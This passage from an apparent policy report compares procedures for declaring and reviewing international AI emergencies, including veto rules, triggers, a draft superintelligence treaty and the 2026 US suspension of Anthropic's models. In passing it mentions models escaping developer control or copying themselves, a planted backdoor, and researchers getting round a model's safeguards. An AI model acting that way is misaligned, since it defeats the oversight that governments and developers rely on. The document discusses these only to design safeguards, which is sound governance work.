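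Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to weaken vetoes, because inaction becomes too harmful. Their case studies suggest that this depends on the crisis. Chatham House attributes the quick response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to banks failing in all the major economies at once, which gave governments the same reason to act. The origin of COVID-19 was disputed, and governments blamed one another. An AI incident that investigators trace to one company's model looks more like COVID-19 in this respect, so it would be unwise to design a procedure that relies on states not using their vetoes.

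### Ways round the veto

The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, can take up a matter when the Council is deadlocked. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's request is a procedural decision, so no member can veto it. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Council called a special session two days later, the Assembly met on 28 February, and on 2 March it demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

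The Assembly voted five days after the veto, but it can only recommend action, and the Russian troops stayed. This limit matters less for a declaration that only informs and advises, which two thirds of the states voting could adopt over American or Chinese objections. The weakness would be the evidence, because few of the 193 delegations could judge for themselves whether a model had escaped its developer's control, whereas everybody could see tanks crossing the Ukrainian border. Many delegations would probably vote with their allies.

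The Council has also set up a procedure in which a veto can restore sanctions rather than block them. When it lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran in 2015, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions off won only four votes, so it failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result as lawful.

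The Council could write a similar rule for AI, under which an agreed measure takes effect after a technical body reports a certain kind of incident, unless the Council votes to cancel it. But the United States and China would first have to vote for a rule that others might use against American and Chinese companies. The Iran rule was easier to adopt because Iran, which stood to lose from it, had no veto.

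### When silence lets the measure go ahead

Under a *blocking vote*, an action goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses this rule for *challenge inspections*. Any member state can demand one at a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The Convention's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

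Stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the 41 members, so any 11 members can keep it going by not voting against it. If the Convention instead required a two-thirds vote to start an inspection, it would take 28 votes, and any 14 members could prevent it. The two rules give opposite results whenever between 11 and 27 members favour the inspection. Suppose 16 favour it, 10 oppose it and 15 are waiting for instructions from their capitals. A vote to stop the inspection would fall 21 short, so it would go ahead under the existing rule, but under the two-thirds rule it would be 12 votes short of starting.

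Invented probabilities can illustrate the effect on errors. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of favouring a well-founded request, since some will be timid or friendly with the accused, and a 20% chance of favouring a baseless one.

| Request | Chance of inspection if 28 votes must start it | Chance of inspection if 31 votes must stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded | 18% | Almost 100% |
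| Baseless | Almost 0% | 18% |

Requiring a vote to start an inspection prevents nearly all needless inspections but misses four out of five real cases. With a blocking vote, almost no real case is missed, but about one in five baseless requests goes through. If an inspection costs little and a secret weapons programme could kill thousands, the blocking vote is clearly better. However, real members don't vote independently. A bloc of 11 that always supports its allies' requests can force through any inspection they request, even a baseless one, so a blocking vote needs some penalty for abuse.

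The Convention also bars both the accuser and the accused from the vote. Stopping the inspection requires three quarters of *all* members, so if both states sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 must vote to stop it, and nine can keep it going. For AI, excluding both parties may matter more than the exact majority, because it removes the home government's veto.

There are three reasons not to expect too much from copying the rule. First, although the vote is fast, the accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but an engineer can delete logs or copy a model's weights much faster. Second, no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is politically risky, and embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. An AI body could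 reduce this problem by letting its own technical staff start the process. Third, the United States and China both ratified the Convention in 1997, which shows that great powers can accept such a rule, but the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ruling on a trade dispute stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which makes rulings about as hard to block as possible. But appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, so a single member could prevent it. The United States blocked the appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A government that can't veto a decision may try to block the staff or budget instead, so an AI procedure has to cover those as well.

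### Triggers and texts prepared in advance

An automatic trigger removes the need for a vote during an emergency, because governments have already agreed on the condition and the consequence. They agree before they know whose model will be involved, which makes it harder for any of them to shape the rule in its own favour.

Chatham House recommends automatic triggers mainly inside countries. When a predefined condition is met, a government would gain powers to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open channels to other governments, subject to the courts and strict transparency. Internationally, states would agree on "red lines", and crossing one would start a protocol. For example, using AI to design a biological weapon would start a protocol for reporting the threat. Bank regulation already works partly like this. After 2008, regulators began scoring the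 largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

The same Chatham House paper sets two further conditions for the modular treaties it recommends that governments draft in advance. Governments must settle the scope, main duties and wording while the text is still a draft, and the text should rely on existing enforcement bodies.

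The paper's main example, the Kigali Amendment, also shows the limits of the approach. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten controls on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. HFCs, the gases covered by Kigali, were not on the list because industry had adopted them as substitutes for the chemicals that the Protocol banned. Adding them required an amendment, which states first proposed in 2009, adopted in October 2016 and brought into force in January 2019. Even with a draft ready, governments had to agree and ratify, whereas they could have acted much faster on a chemical already on the list.

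AI is likely to produce many dangers that are not on anybody's list, and fixed numerical limits can quickly go out of date. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the two limits, in a little over four years (3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100). A model as able as one banned today could then be trained without anyone having to report it. This is why the draft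 also restricts research into better methods and lets officials lower the limits.

People also change their behaviour when they know what will set off a trigger. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders rushed to sell before the pause. On the rule's fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. An AI developer could avoid a trigger less visibly, by stopping a training run just short of the limit or skipping a test that might set it off. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban covering only machine learning would push researchers towards methods it didn't cover.

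Automatic triggers are still useful, and they work best when the measurement is hard to fake and a false alarm does little harm. One example is a rule requiring a meeting after a confirmed theft of a model's weights. Someone must also be able to call a meeting when no trigger has gone off.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The treaty is still worth studying closely because it specifies who decides, and often by when, in more detail than most proposals.

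The highest body is an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, so it does nothing if the two disagree. The Coalition Technical Body, which sits below the Council, tracks chips, checks training runs and gathers reports. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years and can recall them at any time. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions.

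| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently change a limit on training, chips or research | Director-General | Immediate effect; lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves |
| Pause a monitored training run | Technical body | Lasts until it judges the run safe |
| Answer another state's concern | The state in question | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within 5 days |
| Inspect a suspected site | Council, by consensus | None for the decision; access within 24 hours of it |
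| Take "Protective Actions" | Any member state | None; the Council reviews the action afterwards |

Suppose one country tells another at 9 a.m. on Monday that it suspects a secret training run. The acknowledgement is due by 9 p.m. on Tuesday and the explanation by 9 a.m. on Saturday. If the explanation is unconvincing and the Council agrees on an inspection by noon that day, inspectors must have access by noon on Sunday, a little over six days after the first message. A country can save most of that time by requesting an inspection immediately. Either way, officials may watch the site in the 24 hours before inspectors' access is due and search people and vehicles as they leave. These searches would find chips being taken away by truck but would not detect a model being copied over a network.

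Under the draft, deadlock between the United States and China stops large training runs, but it also stops inspections. A large run needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, and an inspection needs the consent of both governments. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they left out its blocking vote, in which the accused state cannot vote. Their draft instead lets the United States and China each refuse inspections of their own sites, the sites that matter most.

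The Director-General's 30-day power is the draft's best idea for emergencies because it allows a fast decision and makes a mistaken one temporary. But it is unclear whether the Council members' general veto applies during the 30 days. If it does, either government could cancel an urgent change within the hour. The power also covers only rules about training, chips and research, so the Director-General could not use it to shut down a finished model that was attacking hospitals, although the technical body could pause the training of its successor.

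If the Council cannot reach a decision, states may act alone. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, may take Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, though it may do so after the action has begun if it has to. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling first. They argue that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that it is safer to put the conditions in writing.

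That argument has some force, but the conditions are too weak. The Council reviews each action afterwards by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If engineers miscounted and a run went 5% over the limit, that presumption would apply, and a neighbouring state would need only to convince itself that force was necessary. Pre-emptive force is also legally doubtful, because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Vetoes in the Council can slow inspections under the treaty, but the rule on Protective Actions lets one state start a war quickly and without prior approval.

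### Two proposals centred on the UN

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes putting AI emergency response under the United Nations. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the project. The report proposes a joint emergency mechanism that could quickly suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments, and restrict the flow of money and technology. A new UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, would coordinate AI governance more broadly and strengthen emergency response. Treaties could gradually add binding duties.

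The report models the mechanism on the WHO's emergency committee. The match is poor because the WHO's recommendations are not binding, whereas freezing funds and stopping research are closer to what the Security Council can order. The proposal includes no voting rule or deadline, so it is unclear whether one official, a majority or every government would have to agree. It would also refer the most sensitive risks to senior political leaders. That makes sense for legitimacy, but it sends the most urgent cases to the people who are hardest to convene at short notice. Still, the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which suggests that people inside Chinese AI companies are at least willing to discuss an international halt.

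Secretary-General Guterres had already proposed something more modest for crises of every kind. In 2021 he suggested an *Emergency Platform*, a set of protocols for bringing together governments, international organisations, companies and others, which a large enough crisis would trigger "automatically". The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) developed the proposal and replaced the automatic trigger with a decision by the Secretary-General. The General Assembly would give him standing authority to convene a platform. He would first consult the presidents of the Assembly and, where appropriate, the Security Council, as well as the relevant governments and agencies, but would not need their consent. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it. Each platform would run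 for a limited period, which he could extend, and he would report regularly to the Assembly.

The platform was meant to bring the right people together and hold them to their promises, but it could not give anyone orders. It would also respond late to many AI emergencies, because it would respond only to a "complex global shock", which must already have severe consequences for a large share of the world's population. The list of possible shocks includes large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so a worldwide AI-driven attack could qualify, but stolen model weights that nobody had yet misused would not.

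Most states liked the general idea of an emergency platform, but many distrusted the details, according to *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024). Some countries in the Global South feared interference in their internal affairs, or suspected that a crisis would count as global only once it hurt rich countries. Other critics thought the platform would duplicate existing agencies, or that Secretary-General Guterres could already convene whomever he liked. The last objection had merit, because in April 2022 he had set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without the platform's authority, and the Assembly welcomed it afterwards. Guterres avoided fixed thresholds for activating the platform because he thought data could mislead, while some participants wanted a numerical threshold to keep politics out of the decision.

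Hoffman traces how the text weakened as states negotiated the Pact for the Future, the agreement that leaders were to sign in September 2024. The January draft encouraged the Secretary-General to write protocols and convene a platform when a shock came. In July, negotiators added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles and stated that platforms must not interfere with the Security Council. By late August, the Secretary-General was only to present protocols "for the consideration of Member States", which gave states a chance to reject the protocols. The final Pact only asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority.

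States objected this much to one official's power to call a meeting, so they would resist a power to halt AI models far more. Many of their objections to the draft concerned who defines the crisis and when the arrangement ends. A narrow AI procedure could address both more precisely than a platform for every possible disaster, which might reduce the resistance.

### The rules compared

The United States and China have the most reason to refuse the rules that would work best in theory. A blocking vote that excludes the home government protects everyone else from a cover-up, but it does little if that government stays outside the treaty. A rule requiring consensus between the two would be much easier to get signed, but it would fail when one of them had something to hide. A possible compromise, which neither government has offered to accept, is to let a technical head act at once for a short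 period, as in the draft treaty, and to require a large majority to cancel the decision so that no single government could.

| Rule | Time to decision | Who can block | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official with expert advice, as at the WHO | Hours to days | Nobody, if the official is determined | Depends on the official |
| Security Council vote | Hours if the permanent members agree; otherwise no limit | One permanent member, or any seven members | Missed emergency |
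| General Assembly special session | Five days in 2022 | More than a third of the states voting | Late or poorly informed finding |
| Chemical weapons blocking vote | 12 hours | 31 of 41 members, acting together | Needless inspection |
| Automatic trigger | Minutes after the measurement | Nobody openly, but a developer can stay under the line | Missed new danger |
| Scher and colleagues: Council decision | No limit | The United States or China | Missed emergency |
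| Scher and colleagues: Director-General's urgent change | Immediate, for 30 days | Possibly either country, by veto | Needless restriction |
| Scher and colleagues: Protective Action | As fast as one state can act | Nobody beforehand | Attack on a mistaken suspicion |
| World Internet Conference: joint mechanism | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on the missing rule |
| United Nations: Emergency Platform, 2023 version | No limit; consultation comes first | Nobody formally | Late response, after wide harm |

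## Matching measures to safeguards: graded powers, expiry and review

A declaration can set off anything from a public warning to an order that takes an AI model away from hundreds of millions of people. A false alarm does far more damage when the measure is severe, so severe measures need safeguards that mild ones don't: written reasons, an end date, a way to challenge the order and a review afterwards. The usual objection, that safeguards take time, applies only to those required before the order is issued.

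### Six measures and who could order them

| Measure | Who carries it out | Who can compel it today |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | The body that declares the emergency | No compulsion needed |
| Demand for data | The developer | National regulators; the European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Expert team on site | National AI safety institutes | The host government |
| Requested pause | The developer | Nobody |
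| Ordered withdrawal | The developer | Its home government; the Commission, within the EU |
| Limits on computing | Cloud companies and data centres | Governments where the machines are, or that control chip exports |

No international body can legally require an AI company to take any of these measures, and only the Security Council could order every state to impose them. In practice, the order has to come from a government, and for a withdrawal that mostly means the United States or China.

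Limits on computing come last because they affect the most bystanders. A data centre that hosts a runaway model may also host a hospital's records system. These limits can still work when every other measure has failed. If thieves have copied a model to rented servers, its developer can no longer withdraw it, but the cloud company can still cut off the servers if someone can identify them.

A requested pause can escape every safeguard, even though it looks mild. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the US government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not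 come forward voluntarily (S&P Global, 2026). A company that receives a request backed by such a threat will usually comply, leaving it no order to challenge in court. An international body should therefore put even its requests in writing, with reasons and an end date.

### China's four levels

China has a national scale of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the country's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 finished its guide for generative AI services, which follows the four phases of China's general emergency law: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery.

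The guide also sorts incidents by severity. The draft had four levels, with "particularly severe" and "severe" at the top, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security*. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) says the final version's grading criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses. Providers must report incidents of "Level 3 and above" immediately and may report the rest routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. In Chinese emergency planning Level 1 is normally the worst, which would make immediate reporting the rule for everything except the lowest level. On the five-point severity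 scale described earlier, 5 is the worst. An international body would have to decide whether its highest or lowest number marks the worst incidents, because a duty officer could easily misread a "Level 1" alert.

Suppose a chatbot provider in Hangzhou finds that somebody has planted a backdoor in its model. The provider assesses the incident, activates its response plan, investigates, repairs the model and tests the service before reopening it. If the backdoor affected only a few test accounts, a routine report is enough. If it exposed the records of a million patients, the provider reports at once and more senior officials take command. Under China's general emergency plan, counties handle ordinary events, cities handle larger ones and provinces handle the worst two levels. If the model had started copying itself, the provider could suspend access and cloud companies could cut off its hardware,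 as Zhang and colleagues suggest for the response phase.

Chinese regulators have already responded to an AI product in stages. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misread instructions and delete emails or core production data. A ministry database carried a warning that attackers could take it over, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to set up monitoring and remove risks as they found them. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so no single operator could withdraw it and the measures had to apply to its users.

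Like California's law, the Chinese scale mostly measures harm already done, so stolen model weights that nobody has misused would score low. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI instead grades models by their dangerous abilities, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop development or release. An international scale needs both kinds of grading. It could also copy the link between the severity of an emergency and the rank of whoever responds. A duty officer could send warnings, the head of the body could demand data or request a pause, and only governments voting together could order a withdrawal or cut off computing power.

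### The American order of June 2026

The closest real case to an emergency withdrawal was a national one. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, was for about 50 organisations doing defensive security work. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

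The administration contacted Anthropic on the day of the order, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Lawfare explains that such letters take effect immediately and skip the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

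In a letter the Commerce Department never published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick gave a legal ground without the facts behind it. That ground also fitted the order poorly. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule he cited is tied to specific countries, while the order covered every foreign person in the world.

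**Appeal.** In practice the remedy was negotiation, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. The 2018 act behind the order exempts such decisions from the law under which American courts ordinarily review agencies, though a court can still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that claim on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

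Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, six days after the models became unavailable. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asks whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would lead to lifting the order, and who would decide. Kessler told Congress in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law required no such review. He also said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

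The department restored approved organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that restrictions remained for everyone else. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

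People outside the United States had no part in any of this. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council complained that users had lost access without notice, and warned that hosting data and computing in France would not prevent it happening again. Politicians in Canada and the Netherlands raised similar concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that the minister's reply did not directly address national security. An international procedure could at least require a government that orders a worldwide withdrawal to tell other governments when the withdrawal starts, why it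 was ordered, and when it is expected to end.

### Was the order proportionate?

Courts in many countries use a *proportionality test* to judge a restriction. They ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefits justify the harm.

Keeping a powerful hacking tool from hostile intelligence services is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is less certain that the order served it. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic says it later found that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. If so, the reported method gave a foreign spy almost nothing new. On the third question, Anthropic trained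 an additional filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The department could have asked for that filter first and switched the models off only if the company refused or failed.

All of this comes from Anthropic, the company that lost its product, and much of it became known only after 12 June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model. An official who had just heard that outsiders could get round Fable 5's safeguards might reasonably have wanted a halt while somebody checked. That would have justified stopping the models for a few days, but it is much harder to justify cutting off every foreigner indefinitely without disclosing the facts to the company.

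Giving reasons would also have helped the government. Earlier in the year, it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military uses of the company's models, and a federal judge found that those measures looked designed to punish the company. Many people therefore suspected that the June order was also a punishment. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what steps were needed to remove it.

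The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the executive should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in statute.

### End dates, and a rising bar for renewal

An *expiry clause* is the simplest safeguard against a measure that outlasts the reason for it. The clause ends the measure on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. WHO temporary recommendations expire after three months, and the Director-General may extend them for up to three months at a time. The emergency declaration itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General ends it.

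Renewal can become a habit, however. The WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014, and by March 2025 its committee had met 41 times and the recommendations were still in force. The danger was real, since the virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But these recommendations were not binding, and renewing a shutdown order forty times would do far more damage.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive may act alone for a week or so, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority can then extend the emergency powers for about two months. The next two months need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman calls this a *supermajoritarian escalator*. South Africa's constitution has a two-step version, in which the first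 extension of a state of emergency needs an ordinary majority and later ones need 60%.

The table applies the escalator to a council of 41 members, the size of the chemical weapons council described earlier, and counts every absence or abstention as a vote against renewal. The last two columns assume that each member independently has an 80% chance of voting to renew if the danger persists, and a 50% chance if it has passed. These probabilities are invented.

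| Share required | Votes needed | Members who can end the measure | Chance of renewal if the danger persists | Chance of renewal if it has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | 21 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 25 | 17 | Almost 100% | 11% |
| 70% | 29 | 13 | 95% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 33 | 9 | 56% | Almost 0% |

If 27 members support a measure throughout, it passes the first two votes and fails the third, ending a little over four months after it began. With 30 supporters, it lasts two months longer. Only a measure with 33 supporters can continue indefinitely.

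On these figures, the steps up to 70% remove nearly all the needless renewals and very few of the justified ones. The last step, to 80%, ends a justified measure almost half the time and prevents hardly any more needless renewals, so an AI body would probably do better to stop at 70%. In practice members would vote in blocs, which strengthens the case for stopping there, since nine allies of one powerful state could end a measure at 80%.

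Ackerman's steeper version is workable because a national legislature can pass an ordinary law when a danger turns out to be lasting. A council of states has no such fallback. Some AI dangers, such as stolen model weights, are lasting, so an AI procedure needs a second route for them. Under the health regulations, the WHO can issue routine advice called *standing recommendations*, as it did for COVID-19 after ending that emergency in 2023. The procedure should also count a new declaration based on the same facts as a renewal. Otherwise, a council could let a measure lapse and declare the same emergency again the next day, which would return the requirement to a simple majority.

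The escalator works well with a blocking vote. If stopping a measure takes 31 of 41 members on the first day but only 13 by the sixth month, a timid council can't block it at the start. The measure's supporters have to produce more evidence as time passes, which is reasonable because they have had longer to collect it.

### Powers that stay and powers that shrink

Governments often worry that an international body will keep the powers it takes in a crisis. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) calls it a *ratchet* when such powers become permanent and a *rollback* when they shrink again, and finds that both happen.

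The WHO's emergency role expanded after one crisis and narrowed after another. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it used unofficial reports, publicly criticised China and advised travellers to avoid Toronto, although no treaty gave it clear authority to do this. States wrote much of this into the health regulations two years later. After criticism of its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, however, the WHO loosened the link between its global alert phases and national measures in 2013. Emergency measures elsewhere have also had both outcomes. In the euro crisis, a temporary rescue fund set up in 2010 gave way to a permanent one in 2012, while the UN's terrorist blacklists were partly rolled back.

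Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to who wins the argument over proportionality. An organisation keeps its powers if it persuades others that they were a suitable and necessary response to the danger, but has to accept limits if its critics win. This explanation fits the cases, but there are few of them, and it is hard to tell who won the argument without looking at the outcome.

It also suggests that a body that prevents an AI disaster may be accused of overreacting. The WHO's response to SARS looked like a success because the disease killed almost 800 people and then stopped. When the WHO was similarly bold in 2009, the pandemic turned out mild and the organization seemed to have panicked. If a body shuts down a runaway model before it harms anyone, the public will see a shutdown and no disaster. The body could then lose its powers even though it used them well, unless it has preserved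 the evidence and someone independent can check it.

The American order looks like the start of a ratchet. The department lifted it but may impose it again, and Kessler told Congress that the same power was a reason for other companies to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the government had still not published its framework for releasing new models. Critics find it hard to argue that a power is disproportionate when they can't read the rules for using it.

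### How one man's case changed the UN's lists

In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no hearing and no evidence, and he could not appeal to an independent body. He sued in the European courts because the EU had carried out the Council's decision through its own regulation.

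The EU's Court of Justice annulled that regulation in September 2008 as far as it applied to Kadi. The court said it was reviewing only the EU's act, not the Security Council's, but in practice it had told 27 governments that they could not carry out a binding UN measure in this way, because Kadi had been unable to defend himself. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013 because at least one of the stated reasons had to be supported by evidence and none was.

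The Court did not require the EU to warn Kadi before freezing his money, since a warning would have let him move it, but it did require the EU to give him reasons and a hearing afterwards. The same approach would work for an AI company that might copy a model or delete logs if it knew an order was coming.

The Council responded to such cases in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who hears petitions from people on the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report on the case. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name, or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on. The office has granted most of the petitions it has decided, which suggests that many of the earlier listings were mistaken or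 out of date.

The Ombudsperson's office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use it. One Ombudsperson resigned in 2021 over a lack of institutional independence. The process is also slow, with four months for gathering information and another two for discussion with the petitioner, before any extensions. A reviewer working at that pace would have finished the Anthropic case about five months after the models became available again.

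An AI body could keep the reversed vote but shorten the deadlines. A company, or a state whose hospitals had lost a service, would petition a standing reviewer cleared to read secret evidence, who would have to answer within, say, ten days. If the reviewer recommended lifting the order, it would end three days later unless the council voted to keep it. Governments would dislike giving an outsider that much influence. But the Kadi judgments showed that courts may refuse to carry out an international order if the person it affects has had no hearing, and an order to a cloud company would come before courts in many countries.

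### Reviews after the event

Redress deals with the people affected by one decision, while a later review examines whether the procedure worked. Health bodies have held such reviews repeatedly. A committee on the 2009 pandemic reported in 2011 that it found no sign that commercial interests had steered the WHO, but it criticised how the WHO had communicated. The Independent Panel on COVID-19 concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency a week earlier, and that many countries then wasted February 2020.

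Aviation has the best-developed model for review. Under international rules, investigators look for the cause of an accident to prevent another, and leave blame to the courts. They should send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar "blameless postmortem" for AI incidents, because engineers speak more freely when nobody is trying to punish them. A separate body has to handle misconduct, since a blameless review doesn't give a victim justice or remove an official who abused a power.

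Reviewers of AI emergencies should examine false alarms and decisions not to act as well as declared emergencies. If only declarations led to inquiries, cautious officials would soon learn that it was safer not to declare an emergency. Reviewers also need a right to the logs from the first hour, since companies may otherwise routinely delete them within weeks.

### How much time the safeguards take

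| Safeguard | When | Delay to the order |
|---|---|---|
| One page of reasons, with an end date | Before | Minutes |
| A written answer on whether a milder measure would do | Before | Minutes |
| A call to the developer | Before, unless warning it would defeat the order | About an hour |
| The evidence, or a summary if it is secret | Within three days | None |
| A council vote on continuing | Within a week | None |
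| A ruling by the independent reviewer | Ten days after a petition | None |
| A public review | Preliminary report in 30 days, final within a year | None |

The call to the developer is the only item that takes long enough for the delay to need justifying. In the invented figures used earlier for false alarms, a halt costs $200 million, and the danger is 5% likely to be real and would cost $10 billion if it were. If 10% of that damage happens in the first day, an hour's delay costs about $2 million on average, so the call is worth making if it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing a needless halt. If half the damage happens in the first day, the chance has to exceed about 5%. In June the models had already been public for three days, and Anthropic's engineers could have checked within hours whether other models found the same flaws, so a call would very probably have been worthwhile.

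When an attack is already spreading by the minute, the official should halt first and call afterwards. The official should also skip the call if they have reason to think the developer would hide evidence or move the model. Both exceptions are easy to abuse, so the page of reasons should state which one the official relied on, and the reviewer should check that it applied.

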